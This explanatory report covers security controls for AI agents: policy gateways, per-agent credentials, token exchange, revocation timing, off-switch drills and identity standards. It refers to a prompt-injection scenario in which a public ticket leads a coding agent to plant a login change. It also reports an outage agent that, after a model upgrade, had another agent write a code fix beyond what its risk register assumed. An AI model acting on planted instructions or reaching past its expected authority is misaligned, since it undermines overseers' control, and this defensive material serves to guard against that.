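The paper's sample rules show why testing matters. The rule for the control software applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace, a named section of the cluster. But agents in this design can't contact the control software directly, so their requests go through tool servers, which have accounts in another namespace. As written, the rule wouldn't apply to the shutdown request unless the tool server passed on the agent's identity. Elsewhere the paper specifies that such rules should also match the tool servers' accounts, but a team that copied only the sample could be relying on a second check that doesn't work. It could find this out by turning off the gateway's rule in a test cluster and sending the forbidden request again.

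Overlap also blocks more legitimate work. If two checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, independently of each other, together they block

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

Somebody also has to keep the two sets of rules consistent as they change, which Podala Narasimha lists among the remaining risks. It makes sense to duplicate checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending out secrets, and to accept a single check for the rest.

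### An identity for every agent

In the ticket example, a credential is the only thing that the harness, the tool server and the code host all handle, so it is the natural place to identify the agent.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, argues that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It warns against long-lived keys because people often leave them in settings files and logs, and anyone who finds one can use it. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

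When an agent works for a person, Podala Narasimha recommends token exchange, an existing part of OAuth. The gateway swaps the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. If U is everything the user may do and A is everything the agent may do, the tool server allows only

U ∩ A

With such a token, the code host could record that the coding agent changed the login page on the developer's behalf. The company could also exclude login code changes from A. But if A includes them, the planted change still goes through.

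The company also has to be able to cancel the identity everywhere. Suppose service i accepts a credential until it expires, after time Tᵢ, or until the service learns that the company has cancelled it, after time rᵢ. The agent, or a thief with its credentials, then keeps some access for

max min(Tᵢ, rᵢ)

where the maximum is over all the services. If nine services use five-minute tokens and a tenth accepts a 90-day key without ever checking for cancellation, the answer can be 90 days.

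A rehearsal can find that tenth service. Podala Narasimha's design has a single action that cancels the agent's accounts, shuts it down, cuts off its network and ends its sessions at the gateway. A team can do this to a test agent and then try its old credentials at every service. CoSAI wants the off switch for the most autonomous agents tested every month or after each deployment. For agents that people supervise more closely, it wants a quarterly test of whether a person can override them.

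The team should also compare its list of accounts with its list of agents to find identities that remain after the company has retired an agent, since a drill on a working agent wouldn't find them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns of these leftover identities.

Cancelling access across several companies is harder. Anthropic offers a switch in Claude Cowork that disconnects every user's agent from outside services at once, including in active sessions, but other vendors' agents need their own switches. In October, SC Media's *Okta* reported on the Blueprint Alliance, a group of about a dozen technology companies that wants containment to be "instant and reversible." It plans to build on existing standards that let one service warn others when a login is no longer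 safe. Because the alliance is new, a deployer should assume for now that it must cancel access at each service separately.

### Agents that act as their users

None of this works well when an agent uses a person's own login. NIST describes developers who run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The company then can't cancel the agent's access without also locking out the developer. NIST suggests running local agents in a secured harness or a sandbox. This limits the damage, but services still can't tell the agent from the developer.

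It's harder still when a consumer's agent visits another company's service. Infosecurity Magazine published an opinion article in October about Amazon's decision to block purchases by Muse, Meta's shopping agent. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that it keeps the credentials in secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in a short text in each web request, but any program can add or omit that text. A signed credential naming both the agent and the customer would be much stronger evidence, but companies haven't adopted a common protocol for it.

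In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how an enterprise might identify its agents. The project at first excluded external agents from untrusted sources (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). It has since expanded to include consumer uses.

In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for the project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for agents to have identities separate from their users' and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to cancel. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It has not yet published its practice guide, which will include example systems built from commercial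 products.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. In comments to NIST the following March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between the fine-grained answers agents need from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. OIDC-A, a draft extension to the foundation's login standard, would add information about the agent and the chain of people and programs it acts for. The group that maintains OAuth is also reconsidering some of its old assumptions, though Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the proposals aren't yet standards.

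Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in a November assessment, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated governments' ability to identify the person who approves an action as strong, and their ability to establish whom an agent acts for as partial. The ability to confirm that a particular action is within the agent's authority was still "to be built." She was discussing public services, but the same check is missing in the case of the planted login change.

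Better identification may also reduce users' privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent reveals about the people it works for. An identifier that every service records could let those services combine their records of one person's activity.

### Keeping up, and small teams

A risk register can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic's guide for heads of security argues that a register reviewed every quarter can't govern systems that change faster than that. The company saw this after November 2025, when it gave a newer model to an agent that helps its staff respond to outages, without changing anything else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it took effect, so no harm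 resulted. But a row in the register stating "this agent can't cause code changes" would have become false without anyone changing the agent's permissions.

Anthropic recommends automating the register. For example, an automated connection test could check the network row every day, and a new model, tool or supplier could trigger a review of every row it affects. Rows that depend on human behaviour, such as careful code review, are hard to automate and need an expiry date instead.

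The strongest objection is that small teams can't do all this. CoSAI's plan allows 30 days for assessment, 90 for implementation and 12 months to reach maturity. A company with three developers is unlikely to spend that long on one coding agent.

Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply "plug-and-play" security tools, such as hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call, so that developers need less expertise. They don't test this proposal, but it has some support. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up in its products, while a proxy it wrote itself failed. Google's cloud already sells a managed sandbox for agents that blocks network traffic by default, according to Podala Narasimha, while customers of Amazon's Kubernetes service have to install and update the isolation software themselves.

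Ready-made components only help if their safe settings are on by default. OpenClaw came with containers, but its main session ran outside them unless the user changed the setting. A flaw in a popular component would also affect everyone who uses it, much as four AI companies shared the same problem with Irregular. No supplier can know which of a customer's files are secret or which changes need a second opinion.

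A small company would still need a short register for those decisions. In the ticket example, it could use a ready-made sandbox, give the agent its own account at the code host, and require a second person to review any change to the login code. The reviewer would need to know the request came from a public ticket, because the planted change looks much more suspicious when a stranger requested it.
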